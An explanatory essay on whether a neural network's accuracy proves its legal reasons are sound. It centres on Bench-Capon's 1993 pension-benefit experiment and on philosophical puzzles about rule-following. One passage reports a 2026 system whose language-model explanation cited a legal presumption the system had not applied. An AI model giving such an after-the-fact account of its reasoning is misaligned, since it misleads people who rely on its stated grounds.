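# Whether a neural network's accuracy shows that its reasons are acceptable

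## What is meant by a network's rationale, and why law asks for one

A neural network is a computer program that learns to classify cases from examples. Given enough past benefit claims and their outcomes, it can learn which new claims to pay and which to refuse without anyone programming in the conditions for the benefit. Developers usually judge such a program by its accuracy, the share of test cases on which its decision matches the correct or recorded one. In law, a matching decision is not enough, because the person who loses may ask why. This raises the question of whether accuracy tells us anything about whether a network's reasons are acceptable. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, examined this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), where some of his networks decided about 99% of test claims correctly while ignoring two of the six conditions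 for a fictional benefit.

### How a network learns from decided cases

A network takes in numbers called features, each recording one fact about a case. A yes-or-no fact becomes 1 or 0, and an age or a sum of money is already a number. Other facts can take several values, and Bench-Capon and Visser point out in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* that the developer must either put these values in some order or give each one its own yes-or-no input.

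Inside the network, these numbers pass through layers of simple units called nodes. Each link between nodes has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The receiving node adds up the weighted signals and sends on a signal that depends on the total. *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks* (Hunter, 1996) gives a toy example of a single node that predicts whether a court will refuse bail. Its features are whether the crime involved violence (weight 0.75) and whether the defendant has prior convictions (weight 0.65). The node signals a refusal when the total exceeds a threshold of 1. A defendant with prior convictions scores 1.4 if the crime involved violence, so the node predicts refusal, but only 0.65 if it did not, so the node predicts bail.

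A program sets the network's weights through training, which starts from random weights and a set of decided cases. The program runs each case through the network, compares the output with the known outcome and uses back-propagation to change the weights so that the difference shrinks. According to Hunter, this typically takes thousands of passes through the whole set. The developer then runs the trained network on a test set of cases not used in training, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Where the cases are real past decisions, "right" means only that the network agrees with what officials or judges decided, even where they were mistaken.

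Training produces a list of weights, and the rule they amount to has to be worked out. In the bail example, with the threshold at 1, the two weights amount to "refuse bail if there was violence and there are prior convictions". With the threshold at 0.7, the same weights amount to "refuse bail if there was violence", and convictions make no difference. At 0.6, either fact is enough. With two features, a reader can recover the rule by trying all four combinations. The smallest of Bench-Capon's networks had 64 inputs and a middle layer of 12 nodes, which makes 780 weights. Sixty-four yes-or-no inputs would allow more than 18 quintillion combinations. The claimant's sex affected the pension age in his example, but he found nothing in the raw weights to suggest that it mattered more than some of the irrelevant "noise" inputs he had added.

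### The decision, the rationale and the stated reasons

Whether a decision is right, how the system reached it, and what reasons someone gives for it afterwards are separate questions that are easily confused. Suppose a benefit is open only to people over 65 with little capital, and a 50-year-old with large savings applies. The correct decision is to refuse. An official who looked only at the savings would refuse, as would one who looked only at the age, or one who turned down everybody from the applicant's street. All three could send the same letter citing the applicant's age, although they reached the decision in different ways.

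A system's rationale is the rule or structure of reasons by which it gets from the facts of a case to a decision. A network has one even if nobody has put it into words, because its output depends on its features in a definite way. A rationale is acceptable if it would justify the decision under the standards of the domain, such as a statute. Bench-Capon also calls such a rationale "sound". An official who checks both age and savings has an acceptable rationale, but one who checks only savings does not, even though this refusal was correct. The second official would wrongly approve a 50-year-old without savings. Acceptability is a matter of degree, since a network might respond to age in roughly the right way but set the limit some years too low.

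People, too, can state reasons that differ from their rationale. Aikenhead (1996) notes in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law* that when experts must weigh many factors, they often reach a conclusion first and fit rules to it afterwards. He also describes a proposal to build legal software that works the same way, with another program supplying the reasons for a network's output. Those reasons might be good law but still have no connection with what the network computed.

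*Machina Pauliana* (2026) combined language models with formally encoded legal rules to judge whether a transaction made before a bankruptcy could be undone under Dutch insolvency law. In one case, the transaction dated from 2005 and the bankruptcy order from 2009. Using the encoded rules, the system correctly rejected a legal presumption about evidence because the two dates were more than a year apart. The written explanation, by the language model Mistral, relied on the presumption anyway, so someone who read only the explanation would have misunderstood how the system reached its verdict.

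### Open texture

Some statutory conditions are less precise than an age limit. Bench-Capon and Visser contrast "aged over 65 years" with the condition that a claimant had good cause for claiming late. An official can check an age against a birth certificate, but courts have to work out case by case whether a stay in hospital or bad advice from a neighbour is good cause. "Good cause" has open texture, which means that its definition does not determine in advance how it applies to new cases.

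The idea owes its place in legal theory to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot decide these cases, because the doubt is about whether the word applies to the facts. A sound decision in the penumbra must therefore rest on something other than logical proof.

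Hart returned to the example of the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), and traced the difficulty to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully settled what they are aiming at. Those who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, buses and motorcycles, but never considered whether quiet should also outweigh a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When that case comes up, someone has to weigh the two interests, and the decision makes the rule more definite.

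The chapter also describes learning by example in a way that fits the training of a network rather well. A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, how slowly he moved, or that he put the hat under the seat. Common sense and some knowledge of what adults think important guide him. A network gets the examples without that knowledge. Training strengthens whatever features accompanied the outcomes, and the cases don't show which of those features were reasons.

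Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the core cases. His example was a military truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that the truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller held nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without consulting the rule's purpose. On Fuller's view, an acceptable rationale has to fit a rule's purpose as well as its words, even in cases that look easy.

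### The hope that networks could learn such concepts

Open texture was a serious obstacle for the legal software of the 1980s, which mostly consisted of hand-written rules. Bench-Capon and Visser describe how a well-known program that encoded the British Nationality Act left the user to decide whether each open-textured concept applied. Writing the rules was also slow, because a programmer had to work with an expert, code each rule, debug the result, and repeat the process whenever the law changed. Researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

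Networks seemed to avoid both problems. Bench-Capon wrote that the method, in its purest form, needs only a body of classified examples and does not require anyone to understand the domain. In *Distribution of Damages in Car Accidents through the Use of Neural Networks* (1991), Lothar Philipps applied the idea to car accidents, where German courts divide the damage between the drivers. He thought a mathematical formula was too rigid and might have distant consequences that were grossly unjust. He proposed feeding the precedents directly into a network, which would settle into a balance among them, and argued that the result could hardly be totally unjust.

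A team at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam had a more practical motive. Its PROLEXS system gave advice on Dutch landlord-and-tenant law. Bench-Capon recalls in a *Book Review* (1995) that the team adopted neural networks as they became popular during the project. Early versions relied on an expert to weight each condition that bore on an open-textured legal concept. According to Aikenhead, this was hard for a human, so the team trained a network to find the weights, with the conditions as inputs and whether the concept applied as the output. *Networks at Work* (1991), by Van Opdorp, Walker and colleagues, presents the work.

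These networks may not have dealt with much open texture. Aikenhead examined one that John Hobson and David Slee had built for the English Theft Act 1968. One of its inputs was whether the defendant had acted dishonestly, so a person had to answer the open-textured question before the network could run. He raised a similar doubt about Bench-Capon's networks, which modelled a whole set of benefit conditions rather than a specific open-textured concept. In his view, as of 1996 nobody had directly investigated whether networks could resolve open texture.

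### Why a legal decision needs a justification

By the early 1990s, networks had done best at interpreting sense data, such as speech, printed characters and sonar. Bench-Capon observed that in speech recognition a correct answer is sufficient justification. Someone who dictates a sentence can see at once whether the program has the words right, and loses little by not knowing how it got them. He also thought that speech recognition and legal decisions differ in structure. The inputs in a sound recording are all of one kind and contribute to the answer in broadly similar ways, whereas the facts of a legal case are of many kinds, and one may matter only in combination with another. For example, where women reach pension age at 60 and men at 65, a claimant's sex makes a difference only between those ages.

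A refused claimant cannot check the answer as a speaker can, because whether the refusal was correct is what is in dispute. To dispute it, the claimant needs to know its grounds. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a decision-maker who stops a person's welfare payments should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, though a full written opinion is not required.

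European data protection law has a comparable duty for automated decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a dispute between a customer and the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that handing over a complex mathematical formula does not meet the duty. A printout of 780 weights presumably would not either. The words "relied on" and "actually applied" refer to the rationale that produced the decision, so they exclude a respectable reason composed afterwards.

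*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tests language models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, similarly puts appropriate legal reasoning above correct prediction, on the ground that courts in a democracy get their legitimacy from such reasoning.

Some legal uses do not need a justification from the network. Hunter had in mind a lawyer who wants a quick estimate of how a judge will probably rule on bail or divide a couple's property. The lawyer can supply the arguments, and the network only has to predict well. Aikenhead adds that the amount of justification a decision needs depends on one's theory of law. Someone who thinks a decision is justified simply because earlier cases with the same factors went the same way could accept that kind of justification from a network. This view is harder to hold for a benefit with statutory conditions, because a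 claimant who fails one of them is not entitled to the benefit, even if officials have mistakenly paid many similar claims.

From his experiment, Bench-Capon drew two conclusions about all such systems. First, good performance does not prove that a network's rationale is acceptable, because a highly accurate network can still disregard conditions that the law makes decisive. Second, the rationale can be judged only with independent knowledge of the domain, meaning knowledge of the correct rule from a statute, experts or published norms rather than from the trained network. If he was right about this, the early hope fails where it was most attractive, in domains that people do not understand. They may be able to train an accurate network for such a domain, but they cannot tell whether its reasons are acceptable.

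## The 1993 experiment on a pension benefit with known rules

Bench-Capon needed to know the correct rule to check a network's reasons as well as its decisions, so he invented an area of law. A computer program applied his six conditions to imaginary claimants, and he could later compare those conditions with what each network had learned.

If the experiment had used a real domain that people do not understand well, nobody could have graded the network's version of the rule. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) used the same benefit to test another kind of learning program in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*. They add that when researchers do not know the relationships in their data, they cannot be certain what a program has discovered and what it has missed. An invented domain also let Bench-Capon produce as many claims as he liked and choose how the unsuccessful ones would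 fail. That choice greatly affected what the networks learned.

### The benefit and its six conditions

Bench-Capon knew this kind of law from his own work. According to Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner's *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* (2013), he worked in the British civil service from 1978 to 1984. In his last years there, at the Department of Health and Social Security, he investigated whether programs that apply encoded knowledge could help large organisations that administer legislation.

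His fictional benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant is entitled to it if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
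5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

He chose these conditions to represent the types found in real benefits. Marriage and absence are yes-or-no facts, and the capital condition is a simple limit. The contribution condition combines five facts, any four of which are enough. Age and distance are harder because the meaning of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. A long distance helps the spouse of an out-patient but rules out the spouse of an in-patient. Neither distance nor patient type alone therefore gives much clue to whether a claim should succeed. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues later ranked the conditions by expected difficulty for a network, from easiest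 to hardest: spouse, absence, capital, contributions, age, distance.

Together, the conditions use 12 facts about each claim. Bench-Capon added 52 "noise" inputs that had no effect on entitlement, for a total of 64. Giving a network every available fact takes the least skill, and he wanted to know whether irrelevant facts would harm the result. He concluded that they made little difference to the networks' performance or rationale.

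### Near-perfect scores

The program generated 2,400 training claims, half of them entitled to the benefit. For each entitled claim, it picked random values that satisfied all six conditions. It divided the 1,200 refused claims into six groups of 200, one for each condition. A claim in the age group, for example, always failed on age, but its other values were random, so it usually failed at least one other condition too. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, call data of this kind type A and report that a refused claim in it fails 4.1 of the six conditions on average.

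Bench-Capon built several networks and described three. They differed in their hidden layers, which are the layers of nodes between the inputs and the output. One had a single hidden layer of 12 nodes, another had two layers of 24 and 6, and the third had three layers of 24, 10 and 3. Each gave a single output between 0 and 1, where 1 meant the claimant was entitled.

Bench-Capon then tested the networks on 2,000 new claims from the same program. The network with one hidden layer decided 99.25% of them correctly, the one with two layers 98.90%, and the one with three layers 98.75%. He thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

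### Two missing conditions

To test whether the networks had learned the pension-age condition, Bench-Capon constructed claims that met the other five conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. If a network had learned the condition, its output would be 0 for women under 60 and men under 65, and 1 from those ages up.

With one or two hidden layers, the output was close to 1 at every age for both women and men. These networks would have paid a five-year-old with a spouse in hospital and a good contribution record. The output of the three-layer network did change with age and sex, but the network classed claimants as pensioners far too early, and its pension ages for women and men were 15 years apart instead of five.

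Bench-Capon used the same method on distance and patient type. This time, the output stayed close to 1 in all three networks, regardless of distance or patient type. The networks had scored about 99% while ignoring the distance condition, and two of them had also ignored age. Distance and age are the two conditions at the difficult end of the list by Steging and colleagues.

The three-layer network was the only one with any trace of the age condition, and it was also the least accurate. Bench-Capon inferred that the most accurate network does not necessarily have the soundest rationale. This comparison is rather weak evidence for that, because the best network got only ten more claims in 2,000 right than the worst. Another random set of test claims might have reversed their order, and the three-layer network's version of the age condition was poor in any case. His later retraining of the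 networks is much better evidence.

### How four conditions can produce 99%

Bench-Capon explained the high scores by noting that a claim which fails one condition has probably failed others too, and a network needs to detect only one failure to refuse it.

Suppose a network tests only the spouse condition and treats the other five as met. It correctly approves all 1,200 entitled claims and refuses the 200 claims that the program designed to fail the spouse condition. Another 1,000 claims should be refused for other reasons, and Bench-Capon assumed that half of these also fail the spouse condition. The network therefore refuses 700 of the 1,200 claims it should refuse, without testing age, capital or any other condition.

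Now suppose that it also knows the capital condition. The program designed 400 claims to fail on one or the other. Of the remaining 800, half fail on marriage by chance, which leaves 400, and half of those fail on capital by chance. The total is 400 + 400 + 200, or 1,000. The same reasoning gives the figures for three and four conditions:

| Conditions known | Designed to fail on a known condition | Fail on a known condition by chance | Refused claims caught (of 1,200) | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims |
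|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

A network that has learned *k* of the six conditions wrongly accepts (1,200 − 200*k*) / 2^*k* claims. With four conditions, that is 400 divided by 16, or 25 claims. Learning the last two adds only about one percentage point of accuracy, even though the law requires all six.

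The assumption that claims fail each remaining condition half the time is only approximate. It implies that a refused claim fails 3.5 conditions on average, fewer than the 4.1 that Steging and colleagues report. They list capital values from 0 to £10,000, so about 70% of random claimants have too much. Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records include four or more payments. With random values from the listed ranges, a network that had perfectly learned the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital would miss about 6 refused claims, not 25. This strengthens Bench-Capon's explanation, because age and distance affect the score even less. It also suggests that his networks, which made 15 to 25 mistakes, had not learned the other four conditions perfectly either.

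Once a network has learned the four easier conditions, ignoring age and distance causes errors on at most about 25 of the 2,400 training claims. Back-propagation then has very little error left to correct, which helps to explain why training left those two conditions out.

Bench-Capon checked his explanation with a test set, of a kind later called type B, in which every refused claim failed exactly one condition. A network that overlooks that condition has no other failure to detect. Accuracy fell to 72.25% for the network with one hidden layer, 76.67% for the one with two, and 74.33% for the one with three.

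If half of these test claims were entitled, as in the training data, a program that approved every claim would have scored 50%, and one that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%. The networks scored between the two. If they approved nearly all the entitled claims, they also approved about half of the claims they should have refused.

### Retraining on claims with a single failure

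Bench-Capon next trained the networks on type B data. He again used 1,200 entitled and 1,200 refused claims, with the refused claims divided equally among the conditions, but each refused claim now failed only the condition it was assigned to. A network that ignored age and distance would get 400 of these training claims wrong, compared with 25 or fewer before, so training had far more errors to correct.

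The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two learned the task, and he ran them on both kinds of test:

| Hidden layers | Trained on type A, tested on type A | Trained on type A, tested on type B | Trained on type B, tested on type A | Trained on type B, tested on type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| 2 | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
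| 3 | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not converge | did not converge |

On the original type A test, retraining left the score of the network with one hidden layer unchanged and raised the score of the network with two by a tenth of a percentage point. On type B claims, both networks improved by more than 20 percentage points.

The rationale had improved as well. When Bench-Capon varied age and sex again, the output now rose steeply from near 0 to near 1, and the gap between women and men was the correct five years. But women qualified at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early. As distance varied, the output now moved in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients, as the rule requires. It was almost exact for in-patients, but out-patients qualified at about 40 miles instead of 50. Bench-Capon called this rationale much more acceptable, though still imperfect.

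He did not explain why the age thresholds came out so low. Steging and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, note that his paper leaves out technical details such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. It also does not specify exactly how he constructed the claims for his probes, or how many he used.

A pension age that is wrong by 15 years reduces the network's accuracy only slightly, so a test may not expose it. In type B data, where the age condition matters most, claims that fail on age are a sixth of the refused claims and a twelfth of all claims. If the ages of under-age claimants are spread evenly from 0 upwards, about a quarter of them fall in the band where the network pays too early, so the mistake affects about one claim in 48, or 2%. The effect is smaller on type A data, because many of these claimants also fail another condition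 and the network refuses them anyway.

### Why success is "no guide"

The problem is clearest in the two versions of the network with one hidden layer, which each classified 1,985 of the 2,000 type A test claims correctly. One version did not use age or distance, and the other used both but with inaccurate limits. Someone who saw only these scores would have no reason to prefer either version.

Testing each version on the kind of data that had trained it would not have helped, though developers often test this way, using part of one collection of cases for training and the rest for testing. The version trained on type A data, which would pay a five-year-old, scored 99.25% on type A claims. That is slightly better than the 97.91% that the version trained on type B data scored on type B claims. Bench-Capon did not consider the networks' scores on their own kind of data significantly different,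 and concluded that success is "no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

Other evidence did separate the two versions, which differed by more than 25 points on the type B test and had quite different graphs of age and distance. But Bench-Capon could produce this evidence only because he knew the conditions. He had to know all six to make a claim that fails on exactly one. To draw the age graph, he had to know that age might matter, that men and women needed separate lines, and which values of the other inputs would not cause a refusal.

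Someone without this knowledge could have varied the age input and found that it made no difference. That finding would have described the network correctly but would not have revealed a fault, because the networks also had 52 inputs that should make no difference, and for all that person knew, age was another. Bench-Capon wrote that without prior knowledge of the domain there would be no way of telling that the four conditions the networks had found were "not in fact the whole story". The improved network raises the same difficulty. Its graph shows a clean rise at 45 for women and 50 for men, which looks like a sensible rule to anyone who does not know the pension ages.

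A person who knew only that the benefit was for pensioners would reject the network that ignored age, but might accept the one that paid women from age 45. Bench-Capon thought that even an early understanding of a domain could help a developer construct test cases and evaluate the rationale, and that a network could help check an existing hypothesis about the rule. He was more doubtful about extracting the rule from a network without such a hypothesis. He tried this by training a network in reverse, with limited success.

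### How far the result reaches

Bench-Capon wrote that the scores and his explanation of them prove little by themselves, because they depend on assumptions about how refused claims fail and perhaps on the type of network. Real claims would not divide equally among six conditions, and Steging and colleagues accept that this division may be unrealistic. The experiment is therefore limited evidence of how often accurate networks have a bad rationale, but a single clear example is enough to show that accuracy does not prove a good one.

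Hunter raised a more basic objection, advising developers not to train legal networks on hypothetical cases. He listed Bench-Capon's networks among those that relied on such cases entirely. He argued that a network trained on cases generated from a rule can only learn to simulate that rule. Discussing another example of cases that merely restate a rule, he pointed out that programming the rule directly would be more efficient and would let the user ask for reasons. This is good advice for developing a commercial product, but Bench-Capon was running a test and needed the rule to mark the answers. Hunter's objection does identify a limit of the experiment, which shows whether a network can recover a single consistent rule, while real judges may decide similar cases by different criteria.

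The benefit also lacked open texture. Bench-Capon acknowledged that the problem appears open-textured only to someone who does not know the conditions. He ran similar experiments in which he blurred the sharp limits and reported broadly identical results without giving figures. Možina and colleagues suggest that the six conditions can be seen as practical versions of vaguer legal concepts, such as "elderly", "close relative" and "sufficient contribution record", which officials turn into facts they can check.

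Both points make the experiment more relevant to everyday benefit decisions but do not bring it very close to the cases Hart had in mind. Blurring an age limit makes the outcome uncertain for people near it, but it does not raise a question the lawmakers never considered, such as whether an electric toy car is a vehicle.

It is also uncertain whether real claims would resemble type A or type B data, but Bench-Capon saw an argument for type B. People are likely to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so unsuccessful claimants would probably fail one or two conditions, and by a small margin. A woman of 58 might apply for a pensioner's benefit, but a child would not. Bench-Capon expected a network to learn a condition more reliably when more of its training cases lay near the boundary, so claims like these could be better training data than his random ones.

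He did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions. That is plausible for a well-known pension age, but seems less so for a rule that treats in-patients and out-patients in opposite ways.

Real records also differ from both kinds of data because they contain wrong decisions. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, cites Dutch research suggesting that more than 20% of decisions under a social assistance law were typically wrong, and a British parliamentary report that put the error rate for Disability Living Allowance at 50%. Every outcome in his 1993 data followed from the six conditions, so accuracy at least measured agreement with the law. If a fifth of the recorded decisions were wrong, a network could agree with 99% of them only by reproducing nearly all the mistakes.

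A developer cannot tell from the records whether the data are type A or type B unless the records include the reasons for each refusal. The developer has to know the conditions to count how many a refused claim fails. Bench-Capon himself concluded that when the conditions are unknown, nobody can tell which type of data trained the network, and so nobody can judge whether its rationale is acceptable.

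A developer who knows something about the conditions can choose better training cases, probe the network and train it again. Bench-Capon thought this was more likely to produce an effective network, but observed that it gives up the attraction of solving the problem without skill or effort. He also observed that the work begins to resemble how programmers already built rule-based systems, by repeatedly drafting, testing and refining them.

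## Why accuracy leaves the rule undetermined, and whether that matters

Bench-Capon thought his scores proved little by themselves, because they depended on how he had generated the refused claims. But every accuracy score depends, by definition, on the cases used to calculate it, in any area of law and for any kind of learning program.

### What an accuracy score measures

Call the correct rule *f* and the rule that a network has learned *h*. Each takes the facts of a case, *x*, and gives a decision. The test distribution, *D*, is the probability with which each kind of case turns up in the test. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the standard definition of error, which is the probability that *h* and *f* disagree about a case drawn from *D*. Accuracy is what remains:

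accuracy of *h* = 1 − P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)), for *x* drawn from *D*

This formula does not describe how *h* reaches its decisions. It also weights each kind of disagreement by how often such cases occur in *D*. A disagreement between the two rules about a kind of case that is rare in the test therefore hardly changes the score, however badly the network would treat the people in those cases.

The pension benefit provides an example that a reader can check by hand. The figures come from a calculation made for this example, not from a trained network, and use the value ranges that Steging and colleagues list for their version of the data. Suppose a rule applies the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital perfectly but ignores age and distance. On type A data, it makes no mistakes on entitled claims or on claims designed to fail one of the four conditions it applies. It can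 go wrong only on claims designed to fail on age or distance, which are a sixth of all claims. It approves such a claim if the claim happens to pass the other four conditions, and the probability of that is

6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.014

A random claimant has a 1.4% chance of having paid enough contributions, being the patient's spouse, not being absent from the UK, and having no more than £3,000. The rule therefore wrongly approves 1.4% of a sixth of the claims, or 0.23% of the total. Its accuracy is 99.77%, a little above the 98.95% that Bench-Capon estimated with rougher assumptions.

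The same rule does much worse on dedicated test sets, in which the correct answer depends on only one chosen condition. Steging and colleagues built one for age and another for distance. In the age set, every claimant meets the other five conditions, and only age and sex vary. The rule approves every claim in both sets, so its score is the share of claimants who are entitled.

| Test data | Refused claims in it | Accuracy of the rule that ignores age and distance |
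|---|---|---|
| Type A | May fail several conditions | 99.8% |
| Type B | Fail exactly one of the six conditions | 83.3% |
| Dedicated set for age | Fail only on age | 42.5% |
| Dedicated set for distance | Fail only on distance | 50% |

A tester could lower the score to zero by using only 40-year-olds who meet the other five conditions, because the rule is wrong for all of them.

Mistakes of this kind are about 71 times as common in type B data as in type A data. A tester who had only type A claims and wanted such mistakes to affect no more than 1% of type B claims could therefore accept at most about one such mistake in every 7,100 type A claims. Aaronson and colleagues prove more generally that the more common a mistake could become among new cases, the more training cases a developer needs for the same guarantee. Their result gives no guarantee if some of the new cases could never have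 occurred in training.

Accuracy can still be evidence about a rationale, to the extent that a bad rationale would have scored differently. On 100 random type A claims, the rule that ignores age and distance has a 79% chance of making no mistakes, so a perfect score is barely evidence against it. On 100 type B claims, that chance is less than one in 80 million, so a perfect score almost rules it out. Bench-Capon's remark that success is no guide to the rationale therefore does not hold for every test. Accuracy on well-chosen cases is good evidence about the fault those cases would expose, but someone has to suspect the fault to choose them.

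### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Bench-Capon's two versions of the network with one hidden layer scored identically on type A claims but had different rationales. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this problem, which it called underspecification, also occurs in much larger systems. Models trained on the same data by the same method, but with different random numbers, may score almost equally well on ordinary test cases and still differ when the cases change. For example, models that detected diabetic eye disease had similar accuracy on familiar kinds of image, but their accuracy varied on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. If a developer picks one such model by its ordinary test score, chance largely determines which rationale it has.

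More recently, Aaronson and colleagues asked when good results should carry over to new kinds of cases. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, where the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training picture. The data do not exclude a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow.

They restrict the learner to sparse rules, which depend on few features. They also require new cases to resemble the training cases in every feature that either the learned rule or the correct rule uses, but allow them to differ in all the others. They prove that, under these conditions and with enough training cases, any sparse rule that fits the training cases will very probably do well on the new ones too.

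For the pension benefit, this guarantee would cover any change in the 52 noise inputs. It would not cover a change from type A to type B claims, because the relevant facts occur in different combinations in the two types. To tell whether the guarantee applies, a developer has to know which features the correct rule uses, which is part of the domain knowledge that Bench-Capon thought necessary.

Favouring rules that use fewer features can also lead to the wrong rule. The correct rule uses 12 facts about a claimant, and the rule that ignores age and distance uses only eight. A training method that favours rules with fewer features and allows an error of a quarter of a percent would select the wrong one.

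### Goodman's riddle and Kripke's sceptic

Nelson Goodman described a more extreme version of this problem in 1946, long before Bench-Capon's experiment, and called it the new riddle of induction. Aaronson and colleagues give a version in which "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence that emeralds are green equally supports the claim that they are grue, although the two descriptions imply different colors from 2030 onward.

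Goodman argued that simplicity cannot justify preferring "green" to "grue", because simplicity depends on vocabulary. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green thereafter) would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and would find green the more complicated idea. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) concedes that complexity theory does not solve the riddle, but adds that people whose basic concepts fit the world poorly should not be surprised when their predictions fail.

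Type B data allow a legal version of grue. A rule that refuses a claim if an odd number of conditions fail, and approves it otherwise, would score 100% on type B data and on the dedicated sets, because refused claims in them always fail exactly one condition. Yet it would pay someone who is both under age and absent from the UK. Type A claims would quickly reveal the error, and a network is unlikely to learn such a strange rule. But the example shows that more than one rule can score perfectly even on difficult cases, and that a tester needs several kinds of cases.

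*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's explanation of why "green" seems more natural than "grue". Quine thought that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that helped their ancestors survive. Networks have no such history, and they rely on some features that humans cannot understand.

Law also differs from the study of emeralds because a legislature chooses which terms matter. Anyone who has the statute knows that age and capital are relevant, while a network trained only on outcomes has to infer this from past decisions.

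Saul Kripke's puzzle, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about what it means to follow a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply it to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both meanings. The sceptic accepts ordinary arithmetic and asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right way to go on.

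One reply is that the person was always disposed to answer 125. Barman and colleagues object that the sceptic can still ask how anyone knows this was a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". Kripke's answer was that a community fixes the rule by correcting people who depart from it.

Barman and colleagues argue that a human speaker takes part in a continuing practice of correction, whereas a model under test is compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a system can produce outputs that match a pattern without following a rule, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what someone does.

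For benefit decisions, this difference depends partly on how an agency uses the network. An official who misreads a condition may be overruled on appeal and decide the next claim differently. An agency could also retrain a network after successful appeals, or leave it unchanged for years.

Kripke's argument doesn't count against networks in particular, because it applies equally to the official, the judge who hears the appeal and any finite set of dedicated test cases. Barman and colleagues conclude, more practically, that testers should systematically extend the range of cases and check whether the model still applies the rule. When they tested models on addition, accuracy was nearly perfect for numbers of the lengths used in training but collapsed for longer ones.

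The pension example is also less extreme than either puzzle. No past observation can distinguish green from grue, or plus from quus, whereas Type A data do contain evidence against the rule that ignores age and distance, though only about six claims in 2,400. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by retraining the network on better data, as Bench-Capon did.

### A lookup table that is always right

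If incomplete coverage were the only problem, being right on every possible case would be enough to show that a system's reasons are acceptable. Steging and colleagues use a domain small enough to consider this, describing the Dutch law on when someone must repair damage with ten yes-or-no facts. This gives 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. They remark that if every case were available, a simple lookup table, which lists each case with its correct outcome, would probably do instead of a network.

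This table cannot ignore a condition. A reader can check whether a fact matters by comparing two rows that differ only in that fact. Someone who lost a case could use the table to find out which changes in the facts would have altered the result, and the answers would be right. A refused claimant could not rely on a network that ignores age for such answers.

Yet the table lacks the notions under which the law groups the ten facts, such as unlawfulness and imputability (whether the act can be attributed to the person). A judgment that cited only a row number would not justify the decision. A court could supply the justification by showing that the row follows from the civil code, but the reasons would then come from the code, and the table would only record its results. Whether the table has the right rationale depends on whether a rationale is only the pattern of decisions or also the reasoning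 behind it. For a person who wants to contest a decision, a complete and correct pattern would remove most of the practical harm.

Outside such small domains, nobody can verify a complete pattern case by case. With the value ranges Steging and colleagues used, the 12 relevant facts in the pension benefit have about 52 billion combinations. Open texture adds a deeper difficulty, because nobody can list all the facts that may matter. A table for Hart's park rule would have no row for electric toy cars if it was written before anyone had thought of them.

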